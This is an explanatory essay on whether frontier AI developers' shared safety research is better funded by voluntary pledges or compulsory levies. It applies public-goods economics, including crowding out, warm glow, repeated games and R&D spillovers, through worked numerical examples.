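# Voluntary pledges and compulsory levies as ways to fund shared AI safety research

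## Shared safety research and two ways to pay for it

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. These *frontier developers* compete for customers, staff and investors but share many safety problems. Each needs to know what goes on inside its models, whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and whether a model that behaves well in a test will behave well in use. A good answer to any of these questions helps all the developers and the public, whichever firm paid for the work. *Shared safety research* is AI safety research whose results are open to all of these developers.

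AI developers can fund shared safety research voluntarily, each choosing how much to give and when to stop, or a government can require them to pay according to a formula. In economic theory, voluntary funding tends to fall short because each firm would rather another firm paid. This is less clearly true of a handful of very large companies that profit from some of the research themselves.

### Public goods, pledges and levies

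Economists call something a *public good* when one party can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to exclude those who do not pay. A published method for finding the concept of deception inside a language model is an example, since many laboratories can use it at once and its inventor cannot take it back.

Some goods have only one of these properties. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives ocean fish stocks as an example of a "common good" and academic journals as an example of a "club good". Fish stocks are hard to keep people away from, but they can run out. Many people can read a journal at once, but only if the publisher gives them access. A safety method that a developer keeps secret is much like a journal, because other firms could use it without depleting it but don't have access to it.

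*Free riding* means benefiting from a good while leaving others to pay for it. A developer free rides when it waits for a rival to publish the deception method and then applies it to its own models. *Underprovision* means spending so little on a good that one more dollar would bring more than a dollar of total benefit to everyone affected. It occurs, for example, when a $10 million project would be worth $4 million to each of five developers, but nobody starts it because no single firm would recover its costs.

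A *pledge* is a voluntary contribution. The giver decides how much to give and can stop giving. For example, a developer might promise $5 million over two years for university research on AI safety and be free not to renew. A *levy* is a compulsory contribution, set by a formula, that funds a stated purpose. A law requiring every frontier developer to pay 0.1 per cent of its revenue into a fund for shared safety research would create a levy.

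There are many proposals to charge AI companies. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists a tax on AI revenue and another on tokens, the small units of text that language models process. A tax counts as a levy here only if its proceeds are reserved for a fixed purpose. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an American bill that would reserve its proceeds, but for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care rather than safety research.

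### Who can use a piece of safety research

The case for shared funding is much stronger for some kinds of AI safety research than for others. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by technique. The table regroups their categories by who can use the results. This grouping is approximate because some categories contain both measurements and remedies.

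| Who can use the result | Categories in the 2024 mapping, with number of papers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who studies or tests models | Mechanistic interpretability (19), safety evaluations (9), power-seeking tendencies (3), model organisms of misalignment (1) | 32 |
| Any developer that trains models | Enhancing human feedback (31), honest AI (3), safety by design (2), unlearning (2) | 38 |
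| Partly any developer, partly one firm | Robustness (10) | 10 |

Open work on understanding and evaluating models comes closest to a public good. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to translate a model's internal numbers into concepts that people can follow. Others build "model organisms", which are simple models given a bad trait, such as deceptiveness, in order to study it. Such findings are useful to universities, regulators and rival firms, and Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability relatively unproblematic to publish.

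Evaluations fit this group slightly less well because they can lose value with use. Once a test is public, its questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then do well because they have seen the questions. The test's makers therefore have a good reason to keep part of it private.

Methods that any developer can copy are a more mixed case. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the answers they prefer. Researchers first developed it for safety, and it also made chatbots far more helpful. *Position* (2025), which proposes that frontier developers release small open versions of their models, cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that inventions are public goods because others can copy the idea, so private firms invest too little in them. But others can copy an idea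 only if they learn of it. When a safety method also makes models more capable, its developer has a commercial reason both to pay for it and to keep it secret. Blomquist and colleagues call this safety-capability entanglement, and add that governments may want to keep such methods from other countries.

Work at the far end serves one firm's product, such as tuning a particular chatbot's filters or closing a loophole that users of one service have found. Most of the benefit stays with the firm. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that firms need little outside encouragement to try to fix hallucination, a model's tendency to present invented claims as fact, because the firm that fixed it would win customers. Publication can even do harm here, which is why robustness falls on both sides of the table. A paper on how a model withstands hostile inputs may help other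 developers defend their own models, but it may also show attackers what to try next.

The mapping covers work only up to mid-2024. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) made a broader count up to March 2025, covering 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six American universities. They found that company research concentrated on alignment, meaning efforts to make a model act as its developer intends, and on testing before release. Only 4 per cent of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with high-risk matters in actual use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, and only four of all the papers addressed moderation and filtering. Both counts include only published research, and firms have least reason to publish work on their own products, so the counts can't show how much of it they do.

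Strauss and colleagues also report some evidence that public output of generative AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. This is weak evidence about safety research today, because it covers generative AI research in general and the data end before the current generation of models. It does suggest that although knowledge never runs out, developers often decide whether outsiders can have it. The definition of a public good can obscure this. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites current and former employees of frontier developers who say that some safety work stays unpublished, partly for public relations reasons, though this evidence is limited and anecdotal. The same essay cites a 2025 study of self-driving cars, in which competition made companies reluctant to share crash data.

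Money for "AI safety", then, funds shared safety research only if the results are made public. Neither a large pledge nor a levy adds to shared research if the money is spent on methods that are kept secret.

### Raising the money and deciding how to spend it

Arguments about pledges and levies often conflate whether payment is voluntary with who chooses the projects. Donors can let someone else choose the projects, and a compulsory levy can still let the firms that pay it decide.

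The most familiar arrangement is voluntary funding that the payer directs, as when a developer funds its own safety team. The three companies in the 2024 mapping funded their 80 papers this way. Nobody required them to do the work, and each chose its own topics.

Voluntary contributions can also go to outside researchers who choose what to study, as when a developer makes an unrestricted gift to a university institute. The AI Safety Fund, a grant pool that developers and philanthropists set up through voluntary contributions, is similar, though how similar depends on who selects the grants.

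Trout proposes something close to a compulsory levy whose payers control how the money is spent. Governments would require the major developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, ideally with a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Because the mutual would benefit from fewer accidents, it would have a reason to fund safety research. Trout says the mandate would in effect force the firms into a joint research venture. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the article.) The payers' control would also affect which research gets funded. Trout concedes that insurers would not pay for speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their policyholders' existing products.

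Canada's Copyright Board applies a compulsory levy to sales of cassettes and CDs. The proceeds go to Canadian artists, and the payers do not direct how the money is used. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) cite the levy as a precedent for a public trust that would control access to training data and charge developers a share of their revenue. This royalty is a borderline case of a compulsory levy, because the trust would negotiate it as the price of the data.

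To interpret the evidence, it helps to separate whether payment is compulsory from who chooses the projects. Suppose one industry relies on donations that the donors control, and another pays a levy to an independent board. If the levy-funded research turns out better, the reason could be that compulsion raised more money or that the board spent it on different things. Critics who fear that officials would choose bad projects are objecting to official control, and a levy with a different board might meet their objection. Likewise, the complaint that firms fund only research that makes them look good is about who chooses, and using outside grant-makers could address it without compulsion.

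### Two claims and an unusual set of payers

The case for a levy rests on the claims that voluntary contributions fund too little shared safety research and that a levy corrects the shortfall.

The case for a levy needs evidence that voluntary funding falls short and separate evidence that a levy would narrow the gap, after subtracting any voluntary spending it displaces. Developers might give far too little, and a levy might still fail to help, because they cut their own voluntary spending by as much as the levy took or because the fund bought poor research. A levy might also raise spending in a field that had no shortfall, and the extra money would then be wasted.

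Economists first tested these claims on citizens and states. Frontier developers differ from both, and the differences do not all point the same way.

There are very few leading AI developers. Strauss and colleagues treat five companies as dominant, and members of a group that small can see who is paying. One member might even gain enough from the research to fund it alone. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with the means and motive to supply a public good whatever the others do. They apply it to states, but it could also describe a developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

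Firms also earn private returns on some safety work, and competition can raise or lower those returns. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others compete to sell products built on it. The competing sellers generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The model provider may invest less than would maximise industry profit or welfare across the whole market, because it does not receive the full value of what it adds. Frontier developers are often in the provider's position, although many also sell products directly. Tsoy studies the safety of what firms sell, so the result applies only partly to open research.

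Competition makes contributing to a shared good more costly for a firm than for a citizen. A developer that pays for a safety method may lose sales to competitors that adopt it, whereas someone who helps pay for a street lamp loses nothing when the neighbours benefit from the light.

On the other hand, developers may share a danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when profit-seeking AI firms would slow down to a safe pace without government. In its model, a disaster would end both firms' profits, so each has a stake in the other's conduct. The model treats the pace of safety progress as fixed, however, so it covers restraint but not whether the firms would pay to speed the research up. In the American nuclear industry, Trout recounts, plant owners concluded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island that they were "hostages of each other", and set up a joint institute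 to inspect plants and conduct research. The institute is hard to count as purely voluntary, because a federal regulator could revoke the owners' licences.

Developers might underfund safety research even if they cooperated perfectly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, which weakens companies' incentive to invest in research that would reduce them. A group of firms could agree on the level of safety research that suits them all and still spend much less than the public would want. Underprovision, as defined above, counts the benefit to everyone affected, so such an agreement would not show that voluntary funding is sufficient.

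Compulsion also works differently on firms than on states or citizens. A government can fine a company or bar it from a market, whereas no authority can reliably make states pay. But companies can escape the burden of a levy in ways that citizens mostly can't, such as by moving activities abroad, passing the cost on to customers, or relabeling work they were already doing as the research the levy was meant to fund.

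## Theory: why voluntary contributions fall short

Each contributor to a public good decides how much to give by weighing its own cost against its own benefit. The best amount for everyone depends on the total benefit, including the benefit to people who pay nothing. Economic theory can show how far voluntary contributions fall short of that amount, and what makes the shortfall larger or smaller.

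### Samuelson's condition

The economist Paul Samuelson defined the best amount of a public good in a 1954 article. *The Economist as Social Physician*, Hammond's history of Samuelson's work on public goods, explains that the article divided all goods into private and public ones. Someone buying bread, a private good, only has to compare the price with their own benefit, but the cost of national defence, a public good, should be compared with the benefits to everyone it protects.

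*Public Goods and Private Goods*, a set of UCSB lecture notes, uses the example of Cecil and Dorothy, who share a flat. Extra space is worth buying as long as the total they would pay for it exceeds its cost. At the best size, the amounts each would pay for one more unit of space add up to exactly the cost of that unit. Economists call this the Samuelson condition. Shared safety research is underfunded when spending is below the level that meets this condition.

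Someone who knew what the good was worth to each person could calculate the best amount, but people have a reason to hide how much they value it. If Cecil expects to pay in proportion to how much he says he wants the space, he does better by saying he hardly wants it. Economic Sociology's *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) quotes Samuelson's remark that each person has a selfish interest in giving "false signals". Samuelson concluded that neither markets nor voluntary payment would reach the best amount. As Hammond points out, he did not say what would. His result therefore supports the claim of a shortfall but does not show that a levy would correct it. A government that set a levy by asking developers how much they valued the research would also get false signals.

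Samuelson's critics objected that few public services fit his definition of a public good. Stephen Enke pointed out in 1955 that highways, hospitals and libraries serve each user less well when others use them too. Samuelson agreed that purely private and purely public goods were extremes and that most real cases were blends. Safety evaluations are also a blend, because they lose value once their questions are public.

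### Five equal developers

An example with invented numbers shows how large the shortfall can be. Suppose that five frontier developers can each contribute to shared safety research, and their contributions total G million dollars a year. Each developer values that total at 20 ln G million dollars a year and pays for its own contribution. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more slowly as G grows, so each additional dollar of research is worth less than the one before. Doubling the total is worth another $13.9 million to each developer, whether it goes from $10 million to $20 million or from $100 million to $200 million. At a total of G, one more dollar of research is worth 20/G dollars to each developer.

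A developer gains by giving another dollar only while 20/G is greater than 1, which means while the total is below $20 million. The total is therefore $20 million in the *voluntary equilibrium*, the set of contributions at which no contributor gains by changing its own, given what the others give. The firms could split that total in different ways. Each might give $4 million, or one might give all $20 million.

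If the five could sign a binding agreement, they would count the benefit to all five. One more dollar is worth 5 × 20/G, or 100/G, to the group, which falls to 1 when the total is $100 million. People outside the industry also benefit. If the research is worth 900 ln G to them, one more dollar is worth (100 + 900)/G to everyone, and the best total for society is $1,000 million.

| Total research ($ million) | How the total comes about | Value of one more dollar to one developer | To all five developers | To everyone |
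|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Each developer decides alone | $1.00 | $5.00 | $50.00 |
| 100 | The five maximise their joint benefit | $0.20 | $1.00 | $10.00 |
| 1,000 | Society maximises total benefit | $0.02 | $0.10 | $1.00 |

An industry setting a levy for its own benefit would therefore choose $100 million. Each developer would pay $20 million and be about $16 million a year better off than if each gave $4 million voluntarily. With a levy of $1,000 million, each would pay $200 million and be about $118 million worse off than under voluntary giving. The developers would vote against the larger levy even though outsiders would gain several times what the developers lost.

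The industry's levy would still be worth having. It would close only $80 million of the $980 million shortfall, but because the first research is the most valuable, it would provide about half of the net benefit that society could gain. That fraction depends on the assumption that the value of research grows logarithmically with spending, and would be different if the value of additional research fell more slowly. It also depends on developers and the public wanting the same research, which may not be the case if the industry chooses the projects.

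### Group size and unequal firms

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that self-interested people would not act in their group's interest unless the group was quite small, or unless coercion or some other special device made them do so. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that this became known as the "zero contribution thesis". In the example the total is low but not zero, because the group is small and the first few million dollars of research are worth a lot to each firm.

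Olson begins with a single member considering whether to pay for the whole good. This member gains if its share of the group's benefit exceeds the cost divided by that benefit. The earlier $10 million project, worth $4 million to each of five developers, fails this test because the cost is half of the group's benefit and each developer's share is a fifth. If one developer stood to gain $12 million of the $20 million, its share would be 60 per cent. It would pay for the project alone, and the other four would receive $8 million of benefit without paying.

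Olson expected large groups to do worse because each member's share of the benefit is usually small. According to lecture slides from UCSD, small groups are also easier to organise, and each contribution makes a bigger difference in them. However, the effect of size depends on whether new members reduce what the existing ones get. A sixth developer that also valued the research at 20 ln G would take nothing from the other five. Voluntary funding would stay at $20 million while the joint optimum rose to $120 million, so the shortfall would grow. If ten firms instead had to divide a fixed benefit of 100 ln G, each would value the research at only 10 ln G and voluntary funding would drop to $10 million.

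Inequality between the firms matters more here. If the five equal weights of 20 are replaced with weights of 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10, they still add up to 100, so the best totals for the industry and for society are unchanged. The developer with the weight of 50 keeps giving until 50/G equals 1, at a total of $50 million. By then another dollar is worth only 40 cents to the second developer and 20 cents to each of the smallest, so they give nothing and the largest firm pays for everything. Varian (1990) likewise found in *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* that when two contributors choose at the same time, the one who values the good more provides all of it.

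The unequal firms reach half of their joint optimum, while the equal ones reach a fifth. A few unequal firms therefore come closer to their optimum than many equal ones, but one of the unequal firms bears the cost, which Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small.

This is only partly reassuring when applied to frontier developers. The weights measure how much a firm benefits from the research, which may not match its revenue or the size of its models. And $50 million is only a twentieth of the total that would be best for society.

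### Moving money between contributors

In the example, a developer's willingness to give does not depend on how much money it has. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, built the more general model that most later work uses. Each contributor divides a fixed income between its own consumption and a gift to the public good. It cares about the total amount of the good but not about who paid for it, and it takes the others' gifts as given. They proved that under very weak assumptions this model has exactly one equilibrium.

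An earlier result, from *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution* (Warr 1983), turned out to be a special case. Warr proved that moving income from one contributor to another leaves total contributions unchanged, even when the contributors have quite different tastes. Economists call this the neutrality result. Suppose developers A and B each give $4 million, and a government then takes $2 million from A and hands it to B. If A gives $2 million less and B gives $2 million more, the total is the same and each has as much left for itself as before, so neither has any reason to change further. Moving money from rich laboratories to poorer ones would therefore produce no extra shared research, as long as all of them were contributing.

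Warr's proof assumes that there is a single public good and that everyone who loses income was giving at least as much as they lose. In their review of the later literature, *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019) explain that neutrality fails when a transfer involves a non-contributor or causes a contributor to stop giving. In one of their examples, three people benefit from a good but only one pays for it. If the other two each give the contributor a dollar, the contributor pays for more of the good, and all three can end up better off.

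The four small developers in the unequal example are in a similar position to those two non-payers. Giving the largest firm cash would not increase its contribution, because its contribution does not depend on its wealth. The small developers would have to make each extra dollar of research cheaper for it, for example by matching part of what it spends.

### What a levy adds

The same logic applies to a levy. Suppose a government charges each of the five equal developers $2 million and spends the $10 million on shared safety research. The firms still have no reason to give once the total reaches $20 million, so their voluntary giving falls from $20 million to $10 million and the total does not change. This effect is called *crowding out*. The levy replaces gifts dollar for dollar until it reaches $20 million, when voluntary giving stops. Above that level, each additional dollar of levy adds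 a dollar of research funding.

| Levy ($ million) | Voluntary giving, equal firms | Total, equal firms | Voluntary giving, unequal firms | Total, unequal firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| 30 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

When the firms are unequal, a levy that is too small mainly changes who pays. A $30 million levy split equally costs each of the five firms $6 million. The largest firm then cuts its voluntary giving from $50 million to $20 million, so total funding stays at $50 million and the amount of research does not change. The largest firm now pays $26 million of that total, and the four smaller firms pay the other $24 million.

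*Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007), an introduction to a journal issue about the 1986 model, lists complete crowding out by lump-sum taxes on givers among the model's surprising results. A lump-sum tax is one whose amount does not depend on what the payer does. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Public Goods* show that, for a single giver, crowding out is complete if the giver pays the whole tax or if its willingness to give does not depend on wealth, as in the example. In the second case, even a grant from general taxation displaces private money dollar for dollar. Otherwise, someone else bears part of the tax, which leaves the giver somewhat richer than if it had paid everything. The giver spends some of the saving on the good, so total funding rises a little.

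In *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity*, Warr (1982) reached a similar conclusion about taxes that help the poor. Donors cut their gifts by a dollar for every dollar the government transfers, so the poor gain nothing until private giving has fallen to zero. The exception is a policy that changes the donor's incentive to give one more dollar.

Anyone designing a levy on developers therefore first needs to know how much shared research the developers already fund voluntarily. A levy below that amount could add the costs of collection and a new funding body without adding any research. A levy above it raises total funding by the difference, provided the fund buys research as useful as what the firms had been paying for.

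### Warm glow and partial crowding out

Complete crowding out depends on the assumption that contributors do not care who pays. Bernheim (1986) argued that this assumption has untenable implications. In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, for example, Andreoni (1988) showed that it makes the share of people who give shrink towards zero as the economy grows. Real charities have many donors, so the model fails to describe charity. A group of five firms is far from that limit, but if the model is wrong about motives, it may also be wrong about levies.

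Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, instead assumes that people value both the total amount of the good and their own gift. Andreoni calls the second motive a "warm glow" and also mentions social pressure, guilt and sympathy as reasons to give. EconPort's *Impure Altruism and Warm Glow* adds the desire for prestige and respect. Paying a tax does not satisfy these motives in the way a gift does, so givers reduce their gifts by less than the tax, and crowding out is incomplete.

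Suppose that each of the five equal developers in the example also gets a benefit of 4 ln g from its own gift g. Without a levy, each gives $8 million, for a total of $40 million. A levy of $10 million lowers voluntary giving by only $4.4 million, to $35.6 million, so the total rises to $45.6 million. Even with a levy of $100 million, the developers still give about $24 million voluntarily.

Staff, customers and regulators may give a firm credit for a donation that they would not give it for paying a tax. This credit is one of several private benefits that a firm can get from funding research. Andreoni's argument shows why a levy might displace less than a dollar of voluntary giving for each dollar it raises. How much less depends on how strongly contributors care about their own gifts, which has to be measured.

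### What the model assumes about benefits and timing

Real developers, unlike those in the example, don't know exactly what the research is worth to them. Uncertainty alone would change little, since a firm could use its best estimate of the benefit. Disagreement matters more. If five firms face the same danger but one believes it to be much greater than the others do, that firm has the highest weight and pays for everything, just as the largest firm did above. Voluntary funding would then depend on the beliefs of the most worried developer and could collapse if its managers changed their minds. *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods* extends the 1986 model to contributors who have private information and identifies conditions under which it still has a single equilibrium, so the theory remains useful even though hidden information makes the outcome harder to predict.

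Not knowing what the research is worth is a bigger problem for whoever sets the levy. In the example, the best total for society is the sum of all the weights. If the research is worth 400 ln G to outsiders rather than 900 ln G, the best total is $500 million rather than $1,000 million. No market price reveals the right total, and the developers have a reason to understate their own weights.

The model also treats safety research as one good. Cornes and Itaya (2004), in *Models with Two or More Public Goods*, found that when there are many public goods, voluntary giving typically produces too little in total and the wrong mix. Interpretability, evaluations and training methods are different goods, and each developer may value them differently. More funding would not correct the mix unless the people spending it chose different projects.

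*Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that Warr's neutrality result also depends on the assumption that contributors ignore their own effect on prices. A household can reasonably do so, but a frontier developer that hires many of the available safety researchers may raise the salaries it pays them all. Exact neutrality is therefore less likely among frontier developers than among small donors.

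Timing can make the shortfall worse. In the basic model everyone chooses at once, but a developer can also announce its decision early and leave the others to respond. Varian found that this typically lowers the total. In the example with unequal developers, the largest firm's net benefit from paying the $50 million is 50 ln 50 − 50, or about $145.6 million. If it instead credibly commits in advance to paying nothing, and the other four then choose simultaneously, the second-largest has a reason to pay $20 million. The largest then gets 50 ln 20, or about $149.8 million, so it does better by refusing, and the total falls from $50 million to $20 million.

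This works only because the second firm cares enough to contribute instead. If the second firm's weight were below about 18, the largest firm would do better to pay. If the smaller firms committed first, they would promise nothing and the largest would still pay $50 million. In practice, the largest firm would have difficulty convincing the others that it will never pay, because once they had all refused, it would want to.

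### Repeated dealing among a few firms

Frontier developers also deal with each other year after year, whereas in the basic model they choose only once. If a firm stops contributing this year, its rivals may stop next year. Game theorists use the prospect of such a response to explain how self-interested parties can cooperate without anyone to enforce their agreement.

Suppose the five equal developers agree to pay $20 million each every year, and to return permanently to $4 million each if anyone fails to pay. While the agreement holds, each firm has a net benefit of $72.1 million a year. A firm that secretly pays nothing gets $87.6 million that year, because the others still provide $80 million of research, but every firm then gets only $55.9 million a year. Compared with keeping the agreement, the firm that cheats gains $15.5 million once and then loses $16.2 million every year. Cheating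 leaves the firm worse off if it values a dollar next year at 49 cents or more today, and most companies value it at much more than that. Voluntary cooperation could therefore bring the total to $100 million without a levy.

Small numbers help mainly because each firm can watch the others. In a large group, a missing contribution is harder to notice and trace. Small size does not itself lower the threshold. If twenty such firms could all see each other's payments, the threshold would fall to 32 cents, because each firm would have even more to lose if the agreement collapsed.

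The argument is therefore weakest in assuming that firms can observe each other's contributions. If the others need three years to discover that a firm has stopped paying, the firm will keep paying only if it values next year's dollar at 79 cents or more. If they need five years, the threshold is 87 cents. Frontier developers keep some of their safety work unpublished, and a firm can relabel work on its own products as shared research, so rivals cannot reliably tell from its budget how much it contributed. Published results are easier to see, but a year with few results may mean only that the research failed. The other firms then risk punishing a partner that kept its promise or letting one that cheated go unpunished.

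Cooperation also requires firms to expect the arrangement to last. Suppose the interest rate is 10 per cent and the arrangement has a 30 per cent chance of ending each year, perhaps because one firm pulls far ahead or goes out of business. A dollar next year is then worth about 64 cents today. That is enough to sustain cooperation if rivals discover cheating within a year, but not if they take two years, because the threshold is then 70 cents. Cooperation may therefore fail in a fast-moving industry even if managers are patient.

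Unequal firms find it harder to agree on shares. Suppose that the developers with weights of 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10 want to reach $100 million and divide the cost in proportion to their weights. The second firm would pay $20 million and have a net benefit of $72.1 million. Without an agreement it gets $78.2 million, because the largest firm pays for $50 million of research anyway, so threatening to end the agreement would not persuade it to pay its share. The second firm would pay at most about $13.9 million and each of the smallest about $6.9 million, leaving the largest to pay at least $65 million. The largest would still gain from such a deal, but it would have to accept paying almost two-thirds of the total for half of the industry's benefit.

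Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain, even when firms can observe each other perfectly. If each firm expects the others to give only $4 million, its own best choice is to give $4 million too, and this can continue indefinitely. However well the five developers cooperate, they have no reason of their own to give more than $100 million.

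## Theory: firms that gain privately from what they fund

A developer that pays for safety research usually gets some benefits that nobody else does. Its engineers learn to use a new method, and some of its best researchers may have joined because the firm does such work. The basic example leaves out these private benefits. Its five equal developers care only about total research, and their voluntary funding stops at $20 million a year. Private benefits raise that total, but how much of the shortfall they remove depends on whether they are new value or come at the expense of rivals.

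### One payment, two products

In *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, Cornes and Sandler (1984) built a model in which a single purchase produces a private benefit for the buyer and a public benefit for everyone. For example, someone who buys coffee grown under shade trees gets a drink and helps preserve habitat for migratory birds. Economists call the two benefits joint products and the purchase an impure public good, the name Cornes and Sandler used in a 1994 version of the model.

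In the model, each unit of the purchase yields β units of the private benefit and γ units of the public one. The buyer keeps buying until the price equals

β × (value to the buyer of one more unit of the private benefit) + γ × (value to the buyer of one more unit of the public benefit).

If β is zero, this is the ordinary model of a public good. A buyer with a large β may purchase a lot without caring about anyone else. But the value to other people is not in the formula, so a private benefit does not by itself make the buyer consider that value.

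Cornes and Sandler write of "easy riding" rather than free riding, because most members of a group give something but less than they should. They measure easy riding by dividing what members give voluntarily by what would be best for the group. The five equal developers give $20 million when $100 million would be best for them, a ratio of 0.2. Voluntary giving can reach the best level in the model, but the case Cornes and Sandler describe requires people to want no more of the public good, which is hard to imagine for AI safety research at its present scale.

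In the basic example, a developer gives less when the others give more. Private benefits can reverse this if they are complements to the public benefits, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. A firm's interpretability team, for instance, may learn more from its own experiments when it can draw on a large published literature. Suppose a developer gets back 40 cents of each dollar it gives when the others spend $20 million, and 60 cents when they spend $30 million. It would then give about $13 million in the first case and $20 million in the second. A levy that paid for the extra $10 million would increase this firm's voluntary giving instead of reducing it.

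NATO provides some evidence of such a change among states. In the 1960s it relied mainly on nuclear deterrence, which protected every member regardless of who paid for it. With conventional forces, more of the benefit is private, because a country can withdraw its troops and use them elsewhere. Under flexible response, which Cornes and Sandler say was introduced in 1973, NATO would meet an attack with conventional forces first and nuclear weapons only later, so each kind of force made the other more useful. The model predicted that allies would then cut their own spending less readily when others spent more. Cornes and Sandler report that a test on nine allies strongly supported this prediction. However, nine countries are a small sample, and developers may not have such clear complements.

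### Private gains in the five-developer example

The most direct private gain from safety research is know-how. A firm that invents a training method understands details that a paper leaves out, and can use the method before its rivals read about it. The work also helps with hiring, because technical staff notice progress in interpretability, though Delaney and colleagues expect few customers to. A reputation for safety brings in customers, and fewer accidents mean fewer lawsuits. If a firm designs a safety test that regulators later adopt, it will face a test that suits its own models. Research may also earn goodwill from officials deciding how strictly to regulate.

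Only some of these gains make the industry as a whole better off. Know-how that makes a product more reliable creates new value for the firm and its customers. But when a researcher chooses one laboratory over another because of its safety work, the first gains roughly what the second loses. The same is true of reputation if customers want the safest of the five firms, since only one can be the safest.

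Suppose that each dollar a developer gives to shared safety research brings it a private return of p dollars, so that giving a dollar costs it only 1 − p dollars. It keeps giving until 20/G, which is what one more dollar of research is worth to it, falls to that cost. The voluntary total is therefore 20/(1 − p) million dollars. If p is 0.6, the total is 20/0.4, or $50 million, two and a half times what the firms would give without a private return.

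If the 60 cents are new value, research is also cheaper for the five firms as a group. It would be best for them to fund research until 100/G fell to 0.4, at a total of $250 million. Voluntary funding is still a fifth of that amount, but the gap has grown from $80 million to $200 million.

If the 60 cents come from business taken from rivals, the five firms as a group gain nothing from them, and the best total for the group stays at $100 million. Competition for customers offsets part of the free riding, so voluntary funding reaches half of that total.

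A firm that shares research can also lose its lead. Suppose each dollar of open research lets rivals win 25 cents of business from the firm that paid for it. Giving a dollar then costs $1.25, and the voluntary total falls to 20/1.25, or $16 million. The best total for the five does not change, because the rivals gain what the giver loses.

| What a dollar of giving does for the giver | Voluntary total ($ million) | Best total for the five ($ million) | Voluntary total as a share of that best | Best total for society ($ million) |
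|---|---|---|---|---|
| No private return | 20 | 100 | 20% | 1,000 |
| Returns 60 cents of new value | 50 | 250 | 20% | 2,500 |
| Returns 60 cents taken from rivals | 50 | 100 | 50% | 1,000 |
| Loses 25 cents to rivals | 16 | 100 | 16% | 1,000 |
| Takes 60 cents from rivals and loses 25 cents to them | 31 | 100 | 31% | 1,000 |

Rivalry can push the firms to give more than is best for them as a group. If each firm takes 80 cents from its rivals for every dollar it gives, voluntary funding reaches $100 million, the best total for the five firms together. At 90 cents it reaches $200 million, and the five would together be about $31 million a year better off if they agreed to halve it. The public would lose from that agreement, because even $200 million is far below the $1,000 million that would be best for everyone.

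Private returns also affect who pays. In the version with unequal developers, the largest firm funds all $50 million and the others give nothing. At that point, another dollar of research is worth 20 cents to one of the smallest firms, so that firm would start to give if it also got back more than 80 cents privately for each dollar it gave. Several firms may therefore contribute even when their stakes in the research are very different, and a small firm's contribution does not show that it values the shared result highly.

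### When rivals do research together

Economists have studied the same tension between helping and harming a rival in ordinary industrial research. They use the term *spillover* for a benefit to firms that did not pay for the research. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models two firms that can cooperate in research while they compete for customers. Each firm first decides how much to spend on research that lowers its production costs, and part of the saving spills over to the other firm. Then both decide how much to produce.

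The effect of cooperation depends on whether one firm's research helps or hurts the other. With this model's straight-line demand curve, a one-dollar fall in a firm's own unit cost raises its sales twice as much as a one-dollar fall in its rival's lowers them. A rival's research therefore helps the firm only if more than half of the saving spills over. If a rival cuts its unit cost by a dollar, that alone lowers the firm's sales by, say, 1 unit. If 80 cents of the saving spills over, the firm's own lower cost adds 1.6 units, for a net gain of 0.6. If only 20 cents spills over, it adds 0.4, for a net loss of 0.6.

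Firms that decide separately ignore both effects. When spillovers are large, they therefore do less research than would maximize their joint profit. Firms that cooperate spend more on research and also produce more, which brings output closer to the best level for society. When spillovers are small, firms that act separately spend more than firms that cooperate, because each does research partly to take business from the other. In an erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin restated the result for small spillovers, which a reversed inequality sign had obscured in the original article.

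Shared safety research has very large spillovers because its results are open to everyone. The theory therefore predicts that developers would do more of it if they set their budgets together, and less of work such as tuning one firm's chatbot, from which rivals learn little. An agreement among developers that covered all safety spending could increase shared research but reduce this competitive work, so competition authorities would have a reason to limit the agreement to research that the firms publish.

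In a 1992 article on joint research ventures, Kamien, Muller and Zang distinguished the effects of sharing findings from those of setting research budgets together. In their model, firms that shared all their findings but chose their own budgets did less research than firms that worked separately, because each could wait for the others. When firms also chose their budgets to maximise joint profit, the combined benefit to customers and firms was highest in most cases. A law that only required developers to publish their safety work might therefore lead them to do less of it.

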